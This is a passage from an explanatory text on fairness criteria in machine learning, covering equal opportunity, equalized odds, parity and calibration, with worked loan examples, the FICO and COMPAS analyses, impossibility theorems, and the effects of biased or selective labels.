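Hardt and colleagues tried their method on US credit scores. The Federal Reserve had obtained the data from the credit bureau TransUnion, and it covered the June 2003 credit records of a nationally representative sample of 301,536 people. The scores are TransUnion TransRisk scores, which range from 300 to 850, but Hardt and colleagues treat them as FICO scores. The sensitive attribute is race, with four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and Black. The group counts in a re-analysis by Responsibly, a fairness toolkit, add up to 174,047, so the comparison by race appears to cover only part of the sample.

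Hardt and colleagues counted anyone who was at least 90 days late on any account during the following 18 to 24 months as a defaulter. They assumed that a lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, which is the rate at a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. Under this assumption, lending to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as turning away a non-defaulter. They then calculated the most profitable thresholds under five policies.

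| Policy | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | nothing; each group has its most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Single threshold | the same score threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | equal acceptance rates among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | equal acceptance rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | equal acceptance rates overall | 69.8% |

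Black non-defaulters were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian non-defaulters under both the maximum-profit and single-threshold rules. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. For each race, the equal-opportunity threshold lay between the maximum-profit and demographic-parity thresholds.

Under equal opportunity, the lender lost 7.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 30.2% under demographic parity. It lost 19.8% under equalized odds because the scores predicted default best among white people, and the lender had to give up that advantage. The lender also lent more cautiously under equalized odds, so non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get loans.

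These percentages apply to one dataset and one break-even point. Hardt and colleagues calculated profits from the score distributions and did not observe any lender using the policies. They also counted default on any existing account, which is far more common than default on a new loan. At a score of 620, the rates are 18% for any existing account and about 2% for a new loan. They chose the broader definition because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly.

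### Who bears the cost

Under equal opportunity, poor predictions for a group reduce the lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear this cost because it, unlike the applicants, can gather better data.

Equalized odds gives the lender a much stronger incentive than equal opportunity to predict well for B. If B made up only 1% of applicants, the lender could satisfy equal opportunity by adjusting B's threshold and accepting a few extra bad loans. Equalized odds would still limit the lender to true-positive and false-positive rates in A that it can also achieve in B, so the cost of predicting B badly would not shrink with B's share of applicants.

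Equalizing the rates can also hurt applicants. In the 200-applicant example, the common rate that adds least to the lender's loss is 70%, which B already has under the single threshold. The lender reaches this rate by raising A's threshold from 50 to 60. Six qualified people in A lose their loans, and nobody in B gains one. A common rate of 80% would instead give loans to three more qualified people in B, but the lender would make two more mistakes overall. Equal opportunity permits either rate, and a lender that minimizes its loss will choose 70%.

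Lowering a threshold harms some borrowers too. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, used group-specific thresholds to predict consumer default in low- and moderate-income areas of the United States, and significantly narrowed the gap in TPRs. The Philadelphia Fed, where they worked, notes that such thresholds also increase the number of people who receive loans and then default.

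Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and using post-processing only when that is no longer an option.

### Knowing the group at decision time

Developers could choose the thresholds without exposing individual records, because this step requires only aggregate statistics. To apply the thresholds, however, they need to know each new applicant's group, because two people with the same score may receive different decisions if they belong to different groups. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, note that developers rarely have attributes such as race, since rules often restrict their collection. Their method lets people disclose the attribute in a privacy-protecting form that developers can still use to train fair predictors.

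Wilms and Heitz acknowledge that even a lender that has the sensitive attribute may not be allowed to use it in decisions. They also show that a model can learn group-specific thresholds without receiving the attribute, if the other features correlate closely enough with it.

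## Conflicts with other group fairness criteria

Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates across groups but does not constrain false-positive rates. A lender can adjust the false-positive rates to satisfy one more criterion, such as equal selection rates or equal precision. If the groups have different base rates, it cannot satisfy all three criteria, however good its data. These trade-offs follow from two identities that relate the rates within each group.

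### Two identities

Let p be a group's base rate and q its selection rate. For any classifier that accepts at least one person in the group:

- **Selection rate:** q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)
- **Qualified and accepted:** TPR × p = precision × q

In the selection-rate identity, a group's selection rate is the share of the group that is qualified and accepted plus the share that is unqualified and accepted. In group A of the loan example, the classifier accepts 80% of the 60% who are qualified and 20% of the 40% who are not, so the selection rate is 48% + 8% = 56%. Both sides of the other identity equal the share of the group that is qualified and accepted. In group A this share is 48%, which is 80% of the 60% who are qualified and also six-sevenths of the 56% who are accepted.

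Now suppose the TPR is the same in both groups. Dividing the second identity for A by the same identity for B cancels the TPRs:

p(A) / p(B) = [precision(A) × q(A)] / [precision(B) × q(B)]

In the loan example, the left side is 60/30 = 2. If the lender equalizes selection rates, A's precision must be twice B's, and if it equalizes precision, A's selection rate must be twice B's. Equalizing both would make the right side 1, which requires equal base rates. The only exception is a TPR of zero, where the classifier accepts no qualified people from either group. Even a perfect classifier doesn't equalize both, since it accepts 60% of A and 30% of B.

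### Three versions of group B

The trade-off is easiest to see if the lender's decisions in A stay the same and the TPR in B stays at 80%, so that 24 of B's 30 qualified applicants get a loan. The only number that changes is how many of B's 70 unqualified applicants the lender accepts.

| | Group A | B, equal FPR | B, equal selection rate | B, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, accepted | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
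| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 46% | 6% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% | 56% | 28% |
| Precision | 86% | 63% | 43% | 86% |

Every version of the lender's decisions satisfies equal opportunity. The original decisions have equal FPRs, so they also satisfy equalized odds, but selection rates and precision differ between the groups. Raising B's selection rate to 56% requires accepting 32 unqualified applicants, so more than half of B's loans go to people who will default. An unqualified applicant in B is then more than twice as likely to get a loan as one in A. With equal precision, six in seven accepted applicants in each group will repay, but an unqualified applicant in A is three and a half times as likely to get a loan as one in B.

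The lender can always raise the FPR in B to 46% by making some decisions at random, but reaching 6% would require scores that separate B's qualified and unqualified applicants far better than before. Without such scores, the lender could still equalize precision by making more errors in A. If it accepted 28 of A's 40 unqualified applicants, precision in A would drop to 48/76, the same 63% as in B, and the FPR in A would be 70%.

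### Demographic parity and equalized odds

If a classifier has the same TPR and the same FPR in both groups, the selection-rate identity gives:

q(A) − q(B) = [p(A) − p(B)] × (TPR − FPR)

For the lender's original decisions, this is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. If the TPR equals the FPR, qualified and unqualified people have the same chance of acceptance, so the classifier is no better than random selection.

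Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive this result and apply it to an imaginary bank with 6,000 experienced workers, 33% of whom repay their mortgages on time, and 2,000 young workers, 10% of whom do. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, the bank selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. If it instead selects 30% of each group and keeps the TPR at 70%, the FPR is 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones.

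Auditors often have no true labels and can compute only selection rates. Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for a test equivalent to demographic parity when an organization uses profiling to pick people for closer investigation. In the mortgage example, the bank would fail that test when its error rates are equal and pass it when they are unequal. Bargh and colleagues recommend looking into base rates before relying on parity, though an auditor without labels can only estimate them.

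Studies of fairness methods have a similar problem if they report only one measure. For this reason, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which tests corrections to model output in eight domains, reports both demographic parity and equalized odds gaps for each.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known real case concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the tool was fair, and both sides had numbers from it to support their positions.

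ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and follows defendants for two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
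| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| TPR | 72% | 52% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Since the label 1 here means that a person reoffended, equal opportunity concerns the people who did not. Among them, COMPAS rated 55% of Black defendants and 77% of white defendants as low risk, a gap of 21 percentage points. ProPublica reported the same finding as a false positive rate (FPR) nearly twice as high for Black defendants. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, since the precision was similar.

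Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. Using one identity to eliminate q from the other gives the equation at the center of her argument:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

Chouldechova proved that if two groups have different base rates and a classifier has the same precision in both, it cannot also have both equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates.

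The usual exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. The equation also allows imperfect prediction with 100% precision, because its right side is then zero in both groups. A lender that accepted 48 qualified people in A, 24 in B and nobody unqualified would have equal TPRs, equal FPRs and equal precision, even though it rejected 18 qualified people. Among those it rejected, 12 of 52 in A (23%) and 6 of 76 in B (8%) would have repaid. If these shares must match as well, the only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

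The equation can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If the tool had a TPR of 72% and a precision of 63% for both groups, its FPR would be 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, so most of the gap would remain. Changing the cutoff does not remove the gap either. Chouldechova found that precision was similar for both groups at every cutoff of 4 or higher, but the error rates still differed, including at the cutoff of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

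According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling ProPublica's dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changes the FPR and the false-negative rate, because each is a share of people with the same true label. Precision depends on the mix of labels, so it falls from 61% to about 52% when calculated with ProPublica's overall error rates and the corrected reoffending rate.

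### When scores are calibrated

Precision depends on a cutoff, but courts and doctors often receive the score itself. The corresponding property for scores is calibration, which means that people with the same score are equally likely to have a true label of 1, regardless of group. If a risk score is not calibrated across races, a judge has a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on a person's race.

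Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter form of calibration, in which the score equals that chance. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among the people in a group with score v, a share v have a true label of 1.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with a true label of 1 have the same average score in both groups.
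- **Balance for the negative class:** people with a true label of 0 have the same average score in both groups.

Balance for the positive class is the version of equal opportunity that applies to scores. A score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible, meaning that a person's features determine their label with certainty. The theorem applies to a human judge's estimates as much as to an algorithm's, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are produced.

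The loan example is enough to follow the proof. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people, 60 in A and 30 in B. Let y be the average score of qualified applicants and x the average score of unqualified ones. By the balance conditions, both averages are the same in the two groups, so:

- **Group A:** 60y + 40x = 60
- **Group B:** 30y + 70x = 30

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every qualified applicant has a score of 1 and every unqualified applicant has a score of 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would describe the same line and have many solutions. For example, giving everyone the base rate as a score would satisfy all three conditions, but it would not distinguish between applicants.

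Calibration also conflicts with parity, even with no condition on errors. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, so the averages are 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B.

Researchers on educational and employment tests were already proving that definitions of fairness conflict in the 1960s and 1970s. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a recent general version. They start from three properties of a score: the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution in both groups among people with the same true label, and calibration in the broader sense. When base rates differ, each pair of these properties conflicts:

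- **Same distribution overall and for each true label:** the score carries no information about the label.
- **Same distribution for each true label, with calibration:** the score predicts perfectly.
- **Same distribution overall, with calibration:** no score satisfies both.

Equal opportunity is weaker than any of these properties because it leaves out people whose true label is 0. It can therefore hold alongside parity, as in the version of group B with 56 acceptances. It can also hold alongside calibration, though this involves a trade-off.

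### Calibration with one equal error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked what happens if a developer insists on calibration and equalizes only one kind of error. They measure errors with average scores. The generalized false-positive rate is the average score of people with a true label of 0, and the generalized false-negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people with a true label of 1. For a calibrated score, the base rate links the two:

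generalized FNR = (1 − p)/p × generalized FPR

Within a group, lowering a calibrated score's generalized false negative rate (FNR) also lowers its generalized false positive rate (FPR), and vice versa. If groups A and B have equal generalized FNRs, the generalized FPR must be 3.5 times as high in A as in B, the same ratio as with equal precision.

Suppose the lender's calibrated scores average 0.80 for qualified applicants in A and 0.72 for qualified applicants in B. The formula then fixes the averages for unqualified applicants at 0.30 in A and 0.12 in B. To equalize the averages for qualified applicants without better data on B, the lender has to make the scores in A worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information at random:

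1. Choose 40% of the applicants in A by lottery.
2. Replace each of their scores with A's base rate, 0.6.
3. Leave the other scores in A and all the scores in B alone.

The scores remain calibrated, because 60% of applicants chosen at random from A will repay. The average score for A's qualified applicants falls to 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.72, which matches B. The average for A's unqualified applicants rises from 0.30 to 0.42 while B's stays at 0.12, so the gap between the two groups' unqualified applicants grows from 18 points to 30.

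Pleiss and colleagues are uneasy about this method because it helps nobody in B and discards what the lender knows about a randomly chosen 40% of A. Yet they prove that no other method achieves lower error rates if calibration is required and the scores for B can't be improved, though another method might spread the burden more evenly within A.

The lowest average score that calibration allows for A's qualified applicants is 0.60, which results from giving everyone in A the base rate. If B's qualified applicants had a lower average, no calibrated score in A could match it.

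In tests on three datasets, the results varied:

- **Income:** Pleiss and colleagues could equalize generalized false-negative rates between men and women, but the difference in false-positive rates grew.
- **Heart disease:** they equalized a weighted sum of the two errors between middle-aged adults and seniors. The groups had almost the same total to begin with, so the correction cost little. The groups could still face different kinds of error.
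- **COMPAS:** no solution existed for false-positive rates. Matching the rate for Black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving each of them the base rate.

They suggest that developers will often do better by choosing either calibration or equal error rates than by combining them in this way. For COMPAS, they think the most useful change would be to improve predictions for Black defendants with more data or better features.

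### How much a small tolerance helps

The theorems so far concern exact equality, which nobody expects of a real system. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If their three conditions hold to within a small error, then the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction must be nearly perfect, and these approximations become exact as the error shrinks to zero. This result does not establish how restrictive the theorem is at a tolerance of, say, 5 percentage points.

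The conflict between these criteria can be small. For example, suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50% and 40%. A classifier accepts 40 of the 50 qualified people in the first group and 32 of the 40 in the second, along with 10 unqualified people from each. The TPR is 80% in both groups, the FPRs are 20% and 17%, and precision is 80% and 76%. The FPRs and precision each differ by less than 5 points, although the classifier is only slightly more accurate than the one in the loan example (81% against 80%).

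In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) listed combinations of false-positive rate, false-negative rate and precision in steps of one percentage point and counted those that satisfied the constraints over a range of base rates. They found 3,640 solutions with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points.

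Solutions are more common when base rates are close to 50%, because the base rate enters Chouldechova's equation as p/(1 − p). Raising the base rate from 40% to 50% multiplies this factor by 1.5, while raising it from 10% to 20% multiplies it by 2.25. High precision also makes solutions more common, because it makes the next factor, (1 − precision)/precision, small.

For accuracy in place of precision, Bell and colleagues have an exact formula. Let γ be the tolerance and Δ the difference in base rates. The share of all combinations of FPR and false-negative rate that work is:

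4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

At a tolerance of 5 points, this is 100% when base rates differ by 10 points, 75% at 20 points and 56% at 30 points. Equal accuracy is easier to add as a criterion than equal precision. If error rates are equal across groups, the accuracy gap equals the base-rate difference times the difference between the FPR and the false-negative rate. In the original loan example, both error rates are 20%, so accuracy is 80% in each group.

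Bell and colleagues then looked at five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, US census data and loans in Taiwan. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and sensitive attribute, they searched for a set of people to select that would nearly equalize the FPR, the false-negative rate and precision, with at least 30% of the selected people being false positives. They found such sets for all but 3 combinations. One of the 3 was a German exam with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. Travel time by race had a larger maximum difference in base rates, 21 points, but the rates were nearer to 50%, and they found sets ranging from 5% to 55% of the people.

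These results show only that a fair selection exists, because the search used the true labels to pick people. A model that sees only features may be unable to find that selection, a problem Bell and colleagues leave open. They also point out that dividing people by several attributes at once, such as race and sex, usually increases the differences in base rates and makes fair selections rarer.

The loan example, with its 30-point difference, is one of the harder cases. If A has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, a 5-point tolerance allows B at best a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15%. Precision in B would then be 71%, still 15 points below A's. The lender could bring TPR, FPR and precision all within 5 points by accepting only 3 unqualified people in A and 2 in B at the same TPR, but that would take a much better classifier.

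Demographic parity was not among the constraints in these tests, and it is often harder to add. In the example with base rates of 50% and 40%, selection rates are 50% and 42%, outside the tolerance. A bound from Matsui Smola and Smola covers this case. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap in selection rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. In each group:

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p(A) − p(B)|

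The left side measures how strongly decisions depend on the true label. It is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect classifier. The lender's original decisions meet the bound exactly, with 0.6 on the left and 0.18/0.3 = 0.6 on the right. If the lender limited each gap to 5 points, the TPR could exceed the FPR by at most 33 points, compared with 60 now. If the base rates were 10 points apart, the same tolerances would impose no limit.

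Equal base rates remove the conflict, so a developer might try to create them by resampling the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that Sariola and colleagues tried this in 2026 with hiring data. Resampling changes the base rates in a dataset but not among the actual applicants. The usual measures appeared to show parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study, an experiment that compares how employers treat similar applicants.

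### The cost in accuracy

A fairness criterion can also reduce accuracy when it is imposed on its own. A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, so any accuracy lost by enforcing them is due to imperfect prediction and can shrink with better data, but better data cannot eliminate the loss from demographic parity.

When two groups have different base rates, any classifier that satisfies parity must make some errors. Each mistake changes the number of people accepted by one, so a group's selection rate can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. If both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates. With base rates of 60% and 30%, at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. Bargh and colleagues cite a paper by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon that establishes such a limit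 for any classifier satisfying parity.

The original decisions produce 40 mistakes among the 200 applicants, and equalizing selection rates raises the total to 58. Equalizing precision lowers the total to 30 if the lender has better scores for group B, but raises it to 60 if the lender has to accept more unqualified people in group A. The same pair of criteria can therefore go with higher or lower accuracy, depending on the information available.

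Satisfying equal opportunity alone often reduces accuracy or profit only slightly. With separate thresholds, it added 2 mistakes in the earlier example, and in the FICO study it reduced profit by 7.2% of the maximum. Bell and colleagues also cite work by Kit Rodolfa and colleagues on four public-policy problems, in which models with nearly equal false-negative rates were as precise as models without that constraint.

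Equalized odds tends to reduce performance more, and Matsui Smola and Smola measured which group loses performance. They defined performance as TPR minus FPR and looked for the best decision rule with equal error rates across groups. Their data covered income for men and women, COMPAS scores for Black and white defendants, and income for white and non-white Californians, with ten random splits of each dataset. In all 30 cases, the rule performed as well on the harder-to-predict group as the best threshold on the same scores. The entire loss fell on the easier-to-predict group, so better data on the harder-to-predict group would reduce it.

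## What equal true-positive rates can and cannot show about discrimination

When base rates differ, a classifier can't satisfy every group criterion at once, so an auditor who finds a gap in true-positive rates has to judge what it means. A lender that lowers people's scores because of their group can produce the same gap as a lender that considers only their wealth. Faulty labels can also create a gap or hide one.

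### Two scenarios with the same statistics

Whether a classifier satisfies equal opportunity depends on only three facts about each person: the prediction, the true label and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such a criterion oblivious, because it doesn't depend on the features or how the classifier uses them. For a yes-or-no decision about two groups, an oblivious test can use only the eight counts in the two confusion matrices. Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration are also oblivious. Outside auditors can often use only oblivious criteria, because the formula and training data behind a score are secret.

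Hardt and colleagues demonstrate the limits of these tests with two imaginary scenarios. Applied to lending, they are:

- **Scenario I:** One feature, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, reveals the applicant's group and nothing more about repayment. The other is a financial record, which is related to group only through whether the person will repay. The most accurate score adds the two features, so it raises or lowers people's scores according to their group.
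- **Scenario II:** The only feature is wealth, which differs between the groups and determines each person's chance of repaying. The most accurate score is wealth alone.

The lender in scenario I seems to profile people, while the lender in scenario II does not seem to discriminate directly. Hardt and colleagues then choose numbers that make the two lenders statistically identical. Let a be +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and let y be +1 for people who will repay and −1 for those who won't.

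- **Scenario I:** the financial record is y plus normally distributed noise, and the score is a plus the record.
- **Scenario II:** wealth has the same distribution within each group as the score in scenario I, and the score is wealth.

In both scenarios, a person with score r repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), whatever their group. Scores, groups and labels therefore have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. A lender that accepts everyone who is more likely than not to repay has a true-positive rate of 98% in group A and 50% in group B in either case, so an oblivious test must give the same result for both lenders.

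The correction is also the same in both scenarios, but its meaning differs. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is r − a. Suppose an applicant from A scores 0.5, which means a 73% chance of repaying, and an applicant from B scores −0.5, which means 27%. After the correction their scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the lender prefers the applicant from B. In scenario I, the corrected score is the financial record, and the applicant from B has the better record. In scenario II, the lender puts a poorer applicant ahead of a wealthier one because of their groups. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a sort of affirmative action and defend it because it gives the lender a reason to predict better.

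Even with access to all the features, an auditor needs outside knowledge of what they mean to tell which scenario applies. A single dataset could contain all three features, with wealth equal to the sum of the other two, and fit either causal story. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither satisfying nor violating their criterion proves whether a system is fair. They recommend treating a gap as a possible problem and investigating it using knowledge of the domain.

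### Labels that record past discrimination

A gap in true-positive rates is a useful warning only if the labels are sound. For risk scores such as COMPAS, the label is usually rearrest, not reoffending, so the profiling that McNamara described can distort the label. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses past spending as a stand-in for medical need. If a minority group has had less access to care, its members may have to be sicker than others to be selected, even when the hospital's model satisfies equalized odds.

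The effect on the measured gap depends on which labels are wrong. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula for a group's measured TPR when labeling errors depend only on a person's group and true label:

measured TPR = (1 − m) × TPR + m × FPR

Here m is the share of people recorded as qualified who are actually unqualified. In the original loan example, the TPR is 80% and the FPR 20% in both groups. Suppose the records wrongly list 20 of A's 40 unqualified applicants as qualified. Then m is 20/80, and the measured TPR in A is 65%. The lender appears to disadvantage A by 15 percentage points, although it approves qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups.

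Random errors in the other direction do not change the expected TPR. If the records list half of B's 30 qualified applicants as unqualified, the lender will have accepted, on average, 12 of the remaining 15, which is still 80%. But the measured FPR in B rises from 20% to 31%, because the 12 mislabeled applicants the lender accepted now count as false positives, so it appears to violate equalized odds.

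Labeling errors are often not random. If a prejudiced loan officer supplied the labels and the classifier learned to imitate that officer, the classifier will tend to reject the people the officer mislabeled. Suppose the lender rejected 6 qualified people in B, and the records label exactly those 6 as unqualified. The measured TPR is then 24/24, or 100%, because the 6 rejected applicants are no longer counted among the qualified.

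Wrong labels also affect what a classifier learns, even if the errors are random. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments in which researchers changed between 20% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. Changing the labels affected equal opportunity much more than underrepresenting the group in the training data did. The disadvantaged group's TPR changed the most.

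### Labels that exist only for accepted applicants

A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Because of this selective-labels problem, equal opportunity can't be measured from accepted people alone. Every qualified person among them has a prediction of 1, so the true-positive rate is 100% in each group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a gap in this rate computed only on the people a policy accepts is always zero.

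A bank can use a second model to predict the missing labels, but that model's errors distort the result. For each group, Valdrighi and colleagues derive:

measured TPR = TPR × (1 − rε/φ)

In this formula, r is the rejection rate, ε is the average amount by which the model overestimates the labels of rejected people, and φ is the share of the group with a label of 1 after the model fills in the missing labels. In B, the lender rejected 62 people, 6 of whom were qualified. If the model marks 16 of the 62 as qualified, rε is 0.10 and φ is 0.40, so the measured TPR is 60% instead of 80%. If the model marks none of them as qualified, the measured TPR is 100%.

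A training algorithm that minimizes the measured gap can exploit such errors without making its decisions fairer. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore limit both the measured gap and the difference in distortion between groups. To guarantee a true gap of at most 10 points, each must be at most 5 points, and the limit is lower if the model overestimates the rejected applicants.

The bank still needs to estimate the model's errors on people it rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate them using people whom earlier policies accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected applicants. This estimate is unstable if the bank almost never accepts such people, so their algorithm encourages some exploratory acceptances. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm came close to the fairness and performance of a decision-maker with access to every true label. A real bank would lose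 money on exploratory loans that default.

Old records can also mislead a lender that is choosing new thresholds. Suppose past loan officers accepted people from B only if their applications were exceptionally strong. The qualified members of B in the records then have higher scores than qualified members of B in general. If the lender sets thresholds to accept 70% of the qualified people recorded in each group, it will accept fewer than 70% of B's qualified applicants. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) gives conditions under which a gap in true-positive rates remains after a lender adjusts its thresholds this way.

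### Recovering the best classifier from biased data

An equal-opportunity constraint can make a classifier more accurate under some kinds of bias in the training data. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider data that is accurate for group A but biased against group B. Qualified people in B may be missing from the data or mislabeled as unqualified.

For example, suppose the best possible classifier is wrong for one-third of people. Of every 300 people it accepts in B, 200 are qualified and 100 are not. If two-thirds of B's qualified people are missing from the training data, about 67 of those 200 remain, alongside the 100 unqualified people. A learner that only minimizes mistakes on this data will reject them all, along with everyone else in B.

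Under equal opportunity, a learner that rejects everyone in B must also reject all of A's qualified people. A's data is sound, so this would add many mistakes in A. If A is large enough, the learner does better by keeping the original classifier, which still satisfies the constraint because randomly omitting some of B's qualified people doesn't change the classifier's TPR on B.

Blum and Stangl prove that this works when two inequalities hold:

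- (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)k − ηβ₀] > 0
- (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηk] > 0

Here r is B's share of the population and η is the error rate of the best classifier. The shares of B's qualified and unqualified people who remain in the data are β₁ and β₀. If a share ν of the remaining qualified people have the wrong label, k is β₁(1 − 2ν). The constrained learner rejects everyone when the top inequality fails and accepts everyone when the bottom one fails.

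In the example, η and β₁ are both one-third, β₀ is 1 and ν is 0, so the method works as long as B makes up less than 75% of the population. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%, the method works for any amount of bias short of removing or mislabeling everyone.

Other approaches recover the best classifier less often in this model:

| Approach | Qualified people missing | Qualified people mislabeled | Both |
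|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the conditions | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |
| Giving B's qualified people more weight | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Equalized odds fails when people are mislabeled because the mislabeling raises B's measured false-positive rate, as in the loan example. Demographic parity fails because the qualified share of B is lower in the data than in reality. If half of each group is qualified and half of B's qualified people are missing from the data, even a perfect classifier selects 50% of A and only 33% of B.

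The theorem assumes unlimited data and equal true base rates in both groups. It also assumes that the best classifier's errors are random and equally frequent in both groups, and that the bias affects all of B's qualified people alike. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in this model. They also extend the result to less uniform errors and other data distributions, provided that the best classifier already satisfies equal opportunity on unbiased data.

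Akpinar and colleagues simulated the case of missing qualified people, using equalized odds as the constraint. Their constrained model, which had seven parameters, matched the best classifier's predictions an average of 84% of the time with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better if no more than 20% of B's qualified people were missing. When the true base rates differed, the constrained model failed to recover the best classifier even with 30,000 examples, and larger differences made the match worse.

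The assumption about base rates is therefore crucial. Blum and Stangl argue that it is realistic in some settings, such as alleged crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. But if B's recorded base rate is low, we can't tell from the data alone whether qualified people are missing or fewer people in B are qualified. If fewer are qualified, the constraint may rule out the most accurate classifier.

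### Whether a gap is unfair in itself

Some philosophers argue that unequal error rates are not unfair even when the labels are perfect. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues this about false-positive rates and says that analogous arguments apply to false-negative rates. If so, those arguments also apply to equal opportunity.

One of Long's examples concerns equal opportunity if an A counts as the advantaged outcome. A teacher grades papers from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, including 2 to papers that deserve an A, and 20 Bs in section 2, including 4 to papers that deserve an A. So 90% of the papers that deserve an A get one in section 1, and 60% in section 2.

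A student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B complains that students in section 1 had better odds. Long replies that the student has no reason to prefer section 1, because the teacher grades both sections the same way and a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either. Long argues that if an inequality gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain that it is unfair to their group, so the inequality alone does not make the procedure unfair.

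These numbers don't quite support the claim that the grading is the same, because 18 of the 20 A grades in section 1 are deserved but only 6 of the 10 in section 2. Long's other example avoids this problem. The organizers of a caving trip want to exclude people over six feet tall but know only the length of each person's stride. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall, so the organizers use one cutoff for everyone. Among people who are short enough, they wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women and 40 of the 80 men. The TPR for eligible people is therefore 80% among women and 50% among men, although the organizers treat any two people with the same stride alike.

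A supporter of equal opportunity could answer that eligible men and women should have the same chance of going. Long accepts this when the organizers know who is eligible. If 150 people are all short enough and 30 must stay behind, a fair lottery gives everyone the same chance. But when eligibility is uncertain, the organizers can equalize the true-positive rates only by treating men and women differently even when they have the same stride.

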